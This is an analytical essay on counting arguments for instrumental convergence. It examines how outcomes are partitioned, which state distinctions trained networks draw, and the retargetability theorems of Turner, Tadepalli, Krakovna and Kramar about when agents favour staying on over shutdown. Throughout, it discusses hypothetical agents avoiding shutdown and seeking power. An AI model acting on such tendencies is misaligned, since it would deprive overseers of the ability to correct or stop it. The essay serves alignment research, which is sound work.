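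Thorstad considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. He gives the four outcomes the values 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those values, 18 rank a crime first. He can represent all four outcomes and values each differently, so the partition is not in doubt. Yet he denies that he could easily have had most of those 24 sets of values, and he doesn't think a longer list of possible crimes would make him more likely to commit one. That seems right, because a partition fixes how many outcomes there are to rank but not how likely training is to produce a given ranking.

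### The partitions in Dreamland

Thorstad's Dreamland is a good test of these distinctions. It is a large network of harmless states, each one step away from any other, that an agent can never leave. Suppose an agent cares only about where it finally settles, and can settle in three places in the ordinary rooms or 97 in Dreamland. If all 100 places count separately, 97% of the possible preference orderings rank a place in Dreamland first.

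If a defender of the theorems accepts that most agents would go there, and therefore that designers have an easy fix, the defender is using the representable partition. This is true at least for an agent whose model tracks which sheep the agent is counting.

The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see through the trick and value all of Dreamland's states equally. This reply uses the valued partition, not the representable one. An agent that sees through the trick must understand Dreamland well, so its model could surely distinguish the twelfth sheep from the fortieth. Sophistication usually adds distinctions like this, but the agent doesn't care about them. If the reply is meant to hold for most sophisticated agents, whatever they want, it needs the trainable partition.

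Taken literally, step 4 implies that most goals favour Dreamland. To avoid this conclusion, the defender has to count only distinctions that the agent could have come to care about. If training would never make an agent prefer one sheep to another, Dreamland is a single outcome, and 3/4 of the orderings favour the rooms.

Thorstad is right that the number of states is then uninformative by itself, since designers could replace one shutdown state with thousands without changing the agent's behaviour. We can still count groups of states instead, but the same test then applies to the rooms. If training would never make an agent prefer one corner of a room to another, the three places to settle also merge, and the split between the rooms and Dreamland is even.

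The case for avoiding Dreamland therefore depends on a difference between what is inside it and what is outside. Such a difference is plausible, because designers train systems to write software or sell things and have no reason to train a preference among imaginary sheep. But if Dreamland's states stood for 97 different mathematical proofs, some designers might well train systems to want particular ones, and the count would favour Dreamland again. So the result depends on what people train AI systems to do, which we can't learn from the structure of the environment.

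### Systems that act on habit

Premise 1 is false of a system that never predicts outcomes. A lookup table with an action for every Pac-Man screen could avoid ghosts perfectly without assigning any value to death or fruit. In the exchange with Turner, Ngo said neural networks might be very good at learning rules of conduct and very bad at learning to plan for results. Ngo and colleagues later called it an open question how much goal-directed planning existing "model-free" policies do, since these have no separate part for predicting the environment. They think a single network could plan towards goals if it learned to represent outcomes, predictions and plans in its weights and activations.

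One fair reply is to restrict the argument to systems that plan, because instrumental convergence is about means to ends and a table of actions has no ends. But this restriction leaves out systems that avoid shutdown by habit, which could be as troublesome in practice as systems that plan to avoid it.

An outcome can also affect behaviour through habit, without the system representing it. Suppose designers reward Pac-Man only for dying at the left exit. Training could produce a network that runs left whenever it sees a ghost, even if the network has no representation of death. The reward function evaluated the outcomes during training, and the network learned only what to do. The outcomes that count as distinct here are those the reward function distinguishes. Turner's older view, which takes the list of outcomes from the designers' encoding, fits these systems better than his later view.

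Many systems probably plan some of their actions and take others from stored responses. A chess program, for example, can play its first ten moves from a stored list and choose the rest by searching ahead. For such a system, it makes sense to use the world model to decide which outcomes count as distinct only when the system is planning.

### Which representation?

Premise 2 assumes that a system has one representation of each outcome, but Hibbard's own account of human motivation has several. He says that when he watches a film, what he sees updates his models of make-believe worlds but not his model of the real world, and that the two kinds of model play very different roles in what he wants.

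An AI system's representations could also conflict with each other. Suppose a household robot can stay on to finish either of two chores, or switch off either until morning or for good. It separates the two ways of being off when it plans tomorrow's chores, but represents both as "off" when it responds to a spoken command. Half of the orderings favour staying on when the four outcomes are counted separately, but the share is 2/3 when the two ways of being off count as one.

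One answer is to count the distinctions in whichever representation the robot uses to evaluate situations. If it always uses both, two situations count as the same only if they are the same in both representations. But if the representation it uses depends on the context, the robot can give the same situation different values on different occasions, and no single function V describes its goals. We could still do a separate count for each kind of decision, but a general claim that most of the robot's possible goals favour staying on would make no sense unless we specified the kind of decision.

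It can also be hard to say where the world model ends and the evaluation begins. V factors through any representation that keeps all the distinctions V makes. In a network whose layers each compute only from the layer before, later layers can merge situations but can't separate ones that an earlier layer has merged. Premises 2 and 3 give us the interface encoding if we take the input as φ, and something close to the valued partition if we take the last layer before the final score. Both choices satisfy V(s) = U(φ(s)), so we can't use the equation to identify which layer is the world model.

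It is better to choose a representation by its role in prediction. The choice is easy in PlaNet because the parts that predict the next state and the reward use the same latent state. In a network without separate parts, researchers would have to find out which internal states it uses to predict what will happen next.

Neural networks usually represent situations as long lists of numbers, and two situations will rarely produce exactly the same list. A strict reading of premise 3 would therefore almost never merge two situations into one outcome. A looser version would still limit how much the values of similar situations can differ. If the value changes by at most L for each unit of distance between representations, two representations at distance d can differ in value by at most L × d. With L = 5 and d = 0.01, the difference is at most 0.05, so the system can't give one of these outcomes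 a value of 10 and the other 0.

Many of the permutations in an ordinary count would do that. The looser version rules them out, but it also turns the question of whether two situations are the same outcome into a matter of degree. Someone then has to choose how close the situations must be to count as one outcome, which gives the modeller back some discretion.

### Goals about things in the world

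The most interesting objection is to premise 3. A goal can refer to something in the world even if the agent doesn't know everything that distinguishes it from other things. For example, a collector might want gold but live before anyone can distinguish it from a certain alloy. The two metals look and feel the same to her, and she has no idea that they are different, so her representations of owning a lump of each are identical. If she later learned to tell them apart, she would probably say that she had wanted gold all along, so it seems that she cared about a difference she couldn't represent.

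Hibbard's agents can be in a similar position. Their designers can't know in advance what the learned model will contain, so they write the utility function in terms of specifications, which the agent must match to structures in its model. The specification of a particular person might include a name, an address, a physical description and photographs. If nothing in the model matches, the agent either fails or keeps searching its environment for a match. An agent that keeps searching has a goal about a person its world model doesn't yet represent.

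This objection doesn't apply to every goal about the outside world. Hibbard wants his dogs to be well, and he would avoid a delusion that made his model of them inaccurate. This is compatible with premise 3, because before he chooses, he can represent a future in which the dogs are hungry and he believes they are fine, and rank it below one in which they really are fine. He uses his model to compare these futures, but his goal is about the dogs themselves, not his later beliefs about them.

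The collector's case is harder, and the best reply is to separate two meanings of "value". If an outcome has value for her only when it is what she was really after, then only the gold has value. But "value" can also mean the weight an outcome has in her decisions. Since the two lumps are identical in her model, she can't choose between them based on which is gold. Counting arguments are meant to predict choices, so the second meaning is the relevant one, and under that meaning the case doesn't refute premise 3.

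It holds only for choices she makes with her present model. Suppose she begins to suspect that there are two metals but can't yet say how they differ. She can take one lump now, or pay to store both until someone invents a test. If gold is worth 1 to her and the alloy nothing, taking a lump now is worth 1/2, and waiting is worth 1 minus the cost of storage. She should wait if storage costs less than 1/2.

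Her model has hardly changed, but it now allows for a difference that she can't describe, and that is enough to make keeping both lumps worthwhile. Counting only the outcomes she can already tell apart would make "a lump of gold" a single outcome and show no advantage in having two. An AI system that expects its world model to improve could have the same reason to wait, provided that its goals refer to things in the world and that it will carry those goals over when its ontology changes. If its goal is only to own something that looks and feels like gold, either lump will do and it has no reason to wait.

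## Which distinctions trained systems draw

Researchers can count outcomes by a system's own world model only if they know which situations the model treats as the same. That depends partly on training, which does little to make a network distinguish two situations if the difference never affects the training objective. Reinforcement learning has formal tests for when an agent can merge two states without losing information it needs, and these tests give some idea of which situations a model would treat as the same after a given kind of training.

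### Tests for merging two states

The strictest of the common tests is bisimulation, which gives the same groups as the model-irrelevance test for choosing φ. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines it, two states s and s′ are bisimilar if these conditions hold for every action a and every group C of merged states:

r(s, a) = r(s′, a)

P(C | s, a) = P(C | s′, a)

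P(C | s, a) is the probability that the next state is in the group C, no matter which member it is.

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes two looser tests. One merges states if, for every action, taking it and then behaving optimally gives the same total reward in both. The other merges states that share an optimal action. In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman include both in a list of five tests that they had set out in 2006. The list also has an intermediate test, which merges states that share an optimal action and the total reward it leads to.

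The tests can disagree even in a tiny game. Suppose there are four rooms and two actions, and rewards don't lose value with time.

| Room | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pays 2, game ends | Pays 0, game ends |
| B | Pays 0, moves to A | Pays 0, game ends |
| C | Pays 2, game ends | Pays 1, game ends |
| D | Pays 5, game ends | Pays 0, game ends |

If only the optimal action has to match, rooms A, B, C and D all merge, because going left is best in each. If the value of the best action also has to match, D separates, because going left is worth 5 there and 2 in the other rooms. If the values of both actions have to match, C separates too, because going right is worth 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Bisimulation also separates A from B, which have the same action values, because the reward for going left comes immediately in A and one step later in B.

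| Test | Groups |
|---|---|
| Bisimulation | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} |
| Equal optimal action values | {A, B}, {C}, {D} |
| Equal optimal action and its value | {A, B, C}, {D} |
| Equal optimal action | {A, B, C, D} |

Walsh, Li and Littman find similar differences in a grid world where a state consists of two position coordinates, a colour and a counter. The agent can change the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, but an optimal agent never does. Merging states only when all their action values match still keeps the colour, because it affects the penalty for changing it. Requiring only the best action and its value to match keeps the two coordinates, and requiring only the best action to match keeps one of them.

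An agent that plans with merged states still finds an optimal policy under every test on the list except equal optimal action. That test fails, for example, if the small game has a starting room where going left leads to A with no penalty and going right leads to D with a penalty of 1. Going right is worth 4 and going left is worth 2, but if A and D are merged, both directions seem to lead to the same state, so the agent goes left to avoid the penalty. A system that stores only the best action for each situation can act well wherever it finds itself yet have no basis for choosing which situation to get into, so it couldn't keep options open on purpose.

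Suppose Pac-Man training gives a reward of 10 for the cherry, 5 for the apple and 0 for death, and the game ends permanently after any of these. All deaths are then bisimilar, whatever initials the final screen shows. A network that merged exactly the bisimilar states would distinguish three outcomes (cherry, apple and death). If the designers had set the reward at 10 for either fruit, the network would also merge the two fruits, and the share of outcome orderings that favour survival would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

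Some common training methods push networks towards these groups. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why a system that learns to predict its own next representation can recover the bisimulation groups, even though nobody computes how similar each pair of states is.

### Models that only need to predict value

Training can also leave a world model with far fewer distinctions than bisimulation would keep. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent with limited capacity shouldn't spend it on predicting everything that happens. It only needs a model that gives the right answers in the calculations it will use for planning. The basic calculation is the Bellman update, which takes a guess v at the value of each state and computes a new one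 by looking one step ahead:

T v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation depends on the policy and on the model's transition probabilities. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and a given set of functions v if they produce the same updates for every policy and function v in those sets.

Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and a function v gives both rooms a value of 3. A model in which the action always leads to the red room is wrong, but it is value equivalent to the true model for v, because both predict 3. The two models are no longer value equivalent if we add a second function that gives the red room 3 and the blue room 0, because the true model predicts 1.5 for that function and the wrong one predicts 3.

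Each new policy or function can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the set includes every policy and every function, only a perfect model of the environment remains. They also show how quickly the set of allowed models shrinks when the rewards are known. With 10 states and 2 actions, a transition model has 180 degrees of freedom. If it must be right for both actions on 5 independent value functions, at most 100 remain, and with 10 independent functions none do.

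In experiments by Grimm and colleagues on small control problems, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity. They think the same principle explains the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and video games by planning with a learned model. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), the advantage of value-equivalent models is that they can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task.

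For the counting argument, value equivalence brings the distinctions a model can represent closer to the distinctions that affect value. If three kinds of death have always had zero value, a value-equivalent model can represent them as one outcome, and then it can't support a preference among them. It can also keep them separate, because the true model is always value equivalent too. Still, a system trained on one narrow task may distinguish far fewer outcomes than one that has to serve many goals. Language models are trained to predict text, which favors representing any difference that affects what people write, including differences that no reward ever depended on.

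### Do networks merge the right histories?

Whether trained networks have partitions this tidy is an empirical question. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies sequence models, which learn to continue a list of moves or words. The settings it uses have a finite number of states and fixed rules. In these settings, two histories lead to the same state if and only if the same continuations are legal after both.

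A model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above some threshold, 1% in the main experiment. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after each. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are valid after one history but not the other.

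Checking only the next move can be badly misleading, although it is easier. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until all of them are full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a model that picks a column at random, with no representation of the board, suggests a legal move in more than 99% of states.

In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues turned each Manhattan taxi ride into an origin, a destination and a list of directions. They then trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. The true state is the current intersection and the destination, on a map of 4,580 intersections. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and another on random walks. The researchers then tested whether a probe, a simple classifier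 that takes the network's internal activations as input, could identify the current intersection.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probe shows that the activations contain information about the current intersection. The low scores on the other tests show that the models don't consistently use it to determine where a driver can go next. The random-walk model separates nearly all the states it should, but it also separates half of the pairs of histories it should merge, so its partition is finer than the map's. The model trained on shortest routes has a partition that is too fine in some places and too coarse in others.

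Suppose a taxi agent can reach a hotel by two routes, or go to the depot and switch off. The true map has two outcomes, one with the agent on and one with it off. If the agent's world model mistakenly treated arriving by each route as a different outcome, and its goals could depend on the difference, there would be three outcomes. The share of orderings of the outcomes that favour staying on would then rise from 1/2 to 2/3.

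The compression test is strict, which lowers the scores. Two histories that lead to the same state should allow the same continuations, so a pair fails if the test finds even one continuation that the model accepts after one history but not the other. This can happen when the probability is slightly above the threshold in one case and slightly below it in the other. But Vafa and colleagues also have evidence that not all the errors are this small. They used the random-walk model's routes to reconstruct its implied street map, which contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When they took correct routes and added random errors at the model's own error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one.

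The errors also affect what the models do. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time with three quarters of its turns replaced. These results are behavioural evidence that the state a model tracks matters for its plans, although the researchers changed the route, not the model's internal state.

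Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were allowed. Its compression score was 0.21, and scores across the eight models ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. The models are several generations old, so these scores are poor evidence about current models, but the results show that a model can solve a problem without merging equivalent descriptions of it.

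### Which boards count as the same?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied how a model generalises when it learns something new. They gave each state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled histories, and recorded its labels for other histories. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels and measured how often the model gave the same label to histories that led to the same state, and different labels to histories that led to different states.

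This method is closer to what a counting argument requires, because randomly labelling states is a lot like shuffling values among outcomes. If a model can hardly learn to label two situations differently, it would probably also be hard to train it to prefer one over the other. The method gives some evidence about the trainable partition, which the compression and distinction tests don't. However, learning a label isn't the same as acquiring a preference, and 100 examples is very little training.

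One of the domains is Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 by 8 board. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network to predict the next move from a transcript, and each network's top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time. Yet the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. On a scale where 0 means no information and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.46 at telling apart boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves. The other four networks also scored higher when the legal moves differed. When the researchers trained a network to output the whole board, the board it produced often had some pieces wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

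Grouping boards by their legal moves is like bisimulation that looks only one step ahead. Two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later, and different winners. A network that represented them identically couldn't rate the one that leads to a win above the other.

The networks don't completely merge boards that have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained the transformer to predict which player had more pieces on the board, which depends on more than the legal moves. It reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same network without the earlier training on transcripts. So the network had learned a good deal about the board that it could use in a new task, even though it generalised poorly from 100 random labels. How finely a network can be trained to distinguish boards seems to depend on how much training one allows.

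Another experiment casts doubt on whether a network has a single partition. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when they fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, its answers didn't follow Newton's law. They fitted a formula to its answers on each of five random samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none close to Newton's law. The same procedure recovered Newton's law each time from a simple predictor given the true masses and positions. If a network uses different shortcuts for different cases, no single φ describes what it represents.

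The same paper includes a small test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model received a planet's positions with a few force values and had to fill in the remaining forces. The results were mostly poor, but they are weak evidence that the models lacked a representation of gravity, because the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces and the models may not have seen that gravity was relevant.

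### What competence implies

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from what an agent can do, rather than looking for a world model in a network as the experiments above do. They prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and they give a procedure for extracting that model from the agent's choices alone.

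Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability when the agent pushes it. A researcher gives the agent a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can step left first and then have the door open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or step right first and have it open more than 60 times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely, so its first step indicates whether the door usually opens more than 60 times. The researcher repeats this with other thresholds. If the agent switches from right to left at about 70, the door opens with probability about 0.7.

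The theorem covers agents that can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, or a choice among such sequences, and that succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as an optimal agent would. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the extracted estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an even chance and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.03 when n is 501. The proof needs only a small subset of the goals. The result does not apply to agents that care only about the next step, because Richens and colleagues construct one that is optimal at next-step goals whatever the transition probabilities are.

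They tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments the agent can't fully observe. It also reduces the number of goals the agent has to be good at.

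The theorem gives limited help with counting outcomes, because the researcher supplies the list of states. The goals are about reaching particular states on that list, and the procedure returns transition probabilities between them. If no goal distinguishes two kinds of death, the theorem doesn't require the agent to distinguish them. But an agent that is competent at goals that do distinguish them must respond to the difference, so the theorem supports expecting a wide range of goals to require a fine-grained world model. Richens and colleagues say they aim to recover the true dynamics, not the subjective model the agent acts on. They can recover something like the subjective model by assuming that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, but this presupposes that it has one.

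The theorem doesn't cover permanent shutdown, because it requires that the agent can get from every state to every other state. Cifuentes keeps this requirement. A robot that someone can switch back on might satisfy it, but the Pac-Man environment with a terminal "game over" state doesn't. The bound is also weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, with n = 501 and δ = 0.1, the error can be about 2 in 1,000. An agent could therefore meet the conditions and still treat a rare power cut as impossible.

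Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A policy could contain all the information needed to predict the environment without ever computing a prediction, much as a complete table of good chess moves contains a lot of information about chess.

### Changing the internal state

Researchers can test whether a system uses a distinction by changing the system's internal representation of it. In the usual method, as Richens and colleagues describe it, researchers first find internal features that track the state of the world, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. They then alter those features without changing the input and check whether the system acts as if the world had changed.

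A probe alone can't show whether a model uses the information the probe finds. Vafa and colleagues point out that several different ways of dividing up states may all be predictable from the same activations, and a probe can't show which one the model relies on. Richens and colleagues add that some of the knowledge may be in the probe, because researchers train it on labelled states. Changing the activations provides a further test. In the taxi model, for example, a researcher could overwrite the activations for the current intersection with those for another one. If the model then gave directions that were legal at the second intersection, its predictions would depend on the information in those activations. If the directions didn't change, the probe might have found information that the model doesn't use.

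Richens and colleagues argue that testing for a causal world model by altering an agent's internal state risks circularity, because expecting the agent to adapt sensibly comes close to assuming that it has such a model. This is a serious objection to using interventions as proof of a world model, but it matters less for counting outcomes. There the question is whether a particular difference affects a particular choice, and an edit that reliably changes the choice is good evidence that the difference affects it.

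If editing a board representation changes which moves a network predicts are legal, the network uses the edited distinction to predict. This doesn't show whether it also uses the distinction to evaluate outcomes. To test that, a researcher would have to change what the agent expects at the end of a plan. In Pac-Man, the researcher could replace the represented apple at the end of the left corridor with a cherry and keep everything else the same. If Pac-Man now turned left when he otherwise wouldn't, his goal would distinguish between the two fruits.

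If an agent makes the same choice after an edit that swaps two outcomes, the edit may have failed, or the agent may value both outcomes equally, however clearly it tells them apart. Such interventions can therefore reveal some of the distinctions an agent values, but they can't show that it doesn't represent a difference. Probes are better suited to finding what a system represents, and fine-tuning to finding what it could come to value.

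Richens and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that some agents without a built-in world model learn to plan anyway. Editing a predicted outcome in such an agent could show which differences its plans depend on, but an agent that acts on habit may have no predicted outcome to edit.

### How much of the partition researchers can recover

Researchers can check a proposed partition, but they can't yet read one directly off a network. In all their tests, Vafa and colleagues compare a model with a list of states that someone has written down, and they name this as a limitation for anyone looking for the exact representation a model uses. The Othello result came from guessing that legal moves might matter and then testing the guess. A list of 10 outcomes has 45 pairs to test and 115,975 possible partitions. A list of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs, and a language model can describe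 far more than 1,000 outcomes.

Even testing every pair might not produce a partition. In a partition, if A belongs with B and B with C, then A belongs with C. But a network can generalise from A to B and from B to C most of the time, and only rarely from A to C. Scores such as 0.46 and 0.63 describe tendencies of this kind rather than membership in a group.

Limited access to models is another obstacle. Vafa and colleagues couldn't fine-tune the commercial language models they tested because the models are proprietary, and they found the full method too expensive to run on them. The models' developers could fine-tune them, run the full method, and edit their internal states.

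Some counts of distinct outcomes depend on only one or two pairs, which makes them easier to check. For the household robot discussed earlier, the count depends on whether the robot distinguishes "off until morning" from "off for good". With access to the network, researchers could probe for that distinction, fine-tune the robot to see how easily it learns to respond to it, and edit the network to see whether the robot's present choices depend on it. This experiment is realistic on current systems, but researchers cannot yet list all the outcomes that a large language model can tell apart.

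## Retargetability theorems: which assumptions they drop and which they keep

Trained agents are rarely optimal, and most can't see everything that matters in their environment. The 2021 theorem of Turner and colleagues assumes an optimal agent that sees the full state, so it doesn't directly cover such systems. Turner and Tadepalli replaced both assumptions with a condition on the procedure that turns a goal into a choice. They call the procedure retargetable if, roughly, changing the goal can move the choice away from the smaller set of outcomes in several different ways. Their result covers many more kinds of agent, but it still requires a list of items to permute.

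### The definition and the proof

Suppose a parameter θ controls what a decision procedure does. In the Pac-Man example with one ghost and two fruits, θ could be the values of the three outcomes. Let Θ be the set of permitted parameters, and let f(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome from the set X. Let A contain only death by the ghost, and let B contain the cherry and the apple.

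The orbit of θ inside Θ consists of the permutations of θ that also belong to Θ. An analyst can therefore leave out goals that the system could never have, whereas the 2021 theorem used every permutation. A procedure favours B over A for most orbit elements, by n to 1, if this holds in the orbit of every θ in Θ:

(number of θ′ with f(B | θ′) > f(A | θ′)) ≥ n × (number of θ′ with f(A | θ′) > f(B | θ′))

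Parameters that make A and B equally likely count for neither side, so at least n/(n + 1) of the orbit either favours B or is tied.

A procedure is multiply retargetable from A to B if each orbit has n permutations that meet three conditions, whichever A-favouring member of the orbit they start from:

1. Each permutation flips the choice, so that the new parameter favours B.
2. The new parameter is still in Θ.
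3. Different permutations never produce the same new parameter, even if they start from different members of the orbit.

The n-to-1 majority follows by counting. Suppose k parameters in an orbit favour A. Applying one of the permutations to them gives k distinct parameters that favour B, because a permutation never maps two parameters to the same one. Each of the other permutations gives another k. These groups don't overlap and all lie inside the permitted orbit, so at least n × k of its parameters favour B. In Pac-Man, n is 2 because there are two permutations, each swapping the ghost's value with that of a different fruit.

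An example in the paper's appendix shows why the swaps have to produce distinct orderings. In it, three of the six orderings lead to death and three to survival, arranged so that swapping any two values always changes the result. Each ordering that leads to death then has two swaps that lead to survival, one for each fruit. These six swaps produce only three different orderings, so the split between survival and death is 3 to 3 instead of 2 to 1.

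The theorem strengthens some of the 2021 results. In the 2021 paper's two-room environment, an agent that maximises long-run average reward can settle in one of three places in the rooms or in the terminal state. The earlier result guaranteed that avoiding the terminal state is optimal for at least half of every orbit, and the new theorem raises this to three quarters. The guarantee is weaker when the larger set's size isn't a multiple of the smaller set's. With three ways to survive and two ways to die, 3/5 of the orderings of distinct values favour survival, but the theorem guarantees only half. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the full ratio holds in such cases.

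### Which procedures qualify

The parameter can steer the choice in many ways. In Pac-Man, with the values 10, 5 and 0, these procedures divide the six orderings as follows:

| Procedure | Orderings favouring survival | Orderings favouring death | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose the lowest value | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, with higher values exponentially more likely | 4 | 2 | 0 |
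| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Choose at random among all three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose death | 0 | 6 | 0 |

All of these except the last are retargetable from death to survival. More generally, Turner and Tadepalli prove that the n-to-1 majority holds for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, as long as B contains n copies of A and the permutations leave the full set of options unchanged. An agent that minimises utility qualifies because two of the three outcomes require survival, so the worst outcome, like the best one, is usually one of those two.

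The random chooser qualifies because the three conditions apply only to parameters that favour death, and it has none, since it always survives with probability 2/3. It ignores its goal, so nobody could retarget it in the ordinary sense. A procedure that always chooses to survive would qualify for the same reason, but one that always chooses death fails because no permutation changes what it does. Retargetability from A to B therefore rules out procedures that favour A under every permutation, but it isn't evidence that a system can pursue many different goals.

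The parameter doesn't have to be a list of values either. In another of the paper's examples, it is a whole number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers saves the agent, which gives survival a majority of 5 to 1 without any mention of how good the outcomes are.

Agents that have to learn what is rewarding can also qualify. A bandit learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions with unknown rewards. In the paper's version there are five actions, and each always pays the same amount, so trying an action once is enough to learn its value. The learner usually repeats the best action it has found, but with probability ε it explores at random. After T trials, it settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. Turner and Tadepalli show that the probability of settling on the best action is at least

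1 − (1 − ε/4)^T

With ε = 0.1, this is about 0.92 after 100 trials, and it passes 1/2 after 28. If the best action is the first one, swapping its reward with any other action's makes the learner likely to settle on that other action. The learner is therefore retargetable from the first action to the other four, with n = 4. It only has to explore well enough for a change in the rewards to affect what it learns, so it doesn't need to be optimal.

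### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use the theorem to ask whether an agent trained on Montezuma's Revenge tends to leave the game's first room. In this Atari game, the player explores a temple, avoids traps and collects treasure. It has been hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare.

The analysis starts with an idealised agent that is rewarded only for the screen it sees after 1,000 steps and always reaches the screen with the highest reward. Many more screens are possible if the agent leaves the starting room, because its score, items and location can all vary. If the screens that require leaving outnumber the others by a factor of n, rounded down to a whole number, then reward functions favour leaving over staying by at least n to 1. This count is cautious, because any screen the agent could have reached without leaving counts as staying, even if the agent left and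 came back.

Real training doesn't search through every possible game, so Turner and Tadepalli also consider reinforcement learning with a simpler reward. At the end of an episode, the agent gets a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch and amulet it is carrying. Designers can retarget the agent by changing how much each item is worth, but only if the agent can find the items during training.

DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly for any change to the item values to get it out of the first room. The room contains one key, which the agent needs to leave. In published experiments, DQN scored zero, so it never picked up the key. Whether a sword is worth 1 point or 1,000, DQN would still receive only rewards of zero, so it would learn the same behaviour.

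Now suppose a better algorithm can explore the next three rooms, one of which contains a sword. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if the agent stays in the first room to keep the key, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their values makes the agent leave to get the sword. But they also say that an agent that leaves can finish with both items, which is better than having only the key if both have positive value. An agent that can find this combination would leave under every such reward, even without the swap. Their conclusion that a strong explorer tends to leave still holds, but the swap matters only for agents that have to choose between the two items.

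The reward also has to give at least two items different values. If every item is worth zero, swapping their values changes nothing, and an agent that stays in the first room by default will still stay there, so Turner and Tadepalli exclude this case.

This is an argument about the algorithms, not a training experiment. Turner and Tadepalli infer DQN's failure from its published score, and say that Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising places and explores from there, is "probably" good enough to be highly retargetable. They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. This is plausible for exploration, since an algorithm can't be redirected towards something it never finds. But a capable system could still make some choices that aren't retargetable. For example, training could make it obey shutdown commands whatever its other goals were. Turner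 and Tadepalli accept that their results don't apply to such decisions.

### Goals that fit the training data

Designers don't choose rewards at random, and training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the counting argument still works for the goals that remain. They assume that an agent learns a goal during training that may differ from the reward its designers used. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function that makes the trained agent's actions optimal in the states it visited during training.

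Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fits both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When other researchers put the coin somewhere else in a test, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in a new state where it can shut down or do something else. During training, the agent never visited the shutdown state or any of the states it can reach from this new state, so the training data don't determine how much it values them. Swapping the values of these states gives another goal that fits the training data, which is the second condition for retargetability.

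To show that a swap can flip the choice, they use recurrent states, which the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects the value of a recurrent state on every visit but the value of shutdown only once. Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state under a policy that reaches it and keeps returning, with a visit t steps from now counting as γ^(t−1). If the agent can reach a room in k steps and then stay there,

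V = γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ)

V is above 1 for any γ between 0 and 1 if the room is one step away, but only for γ above about 0.82 if it is ten steps away. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit for every recurrent state.

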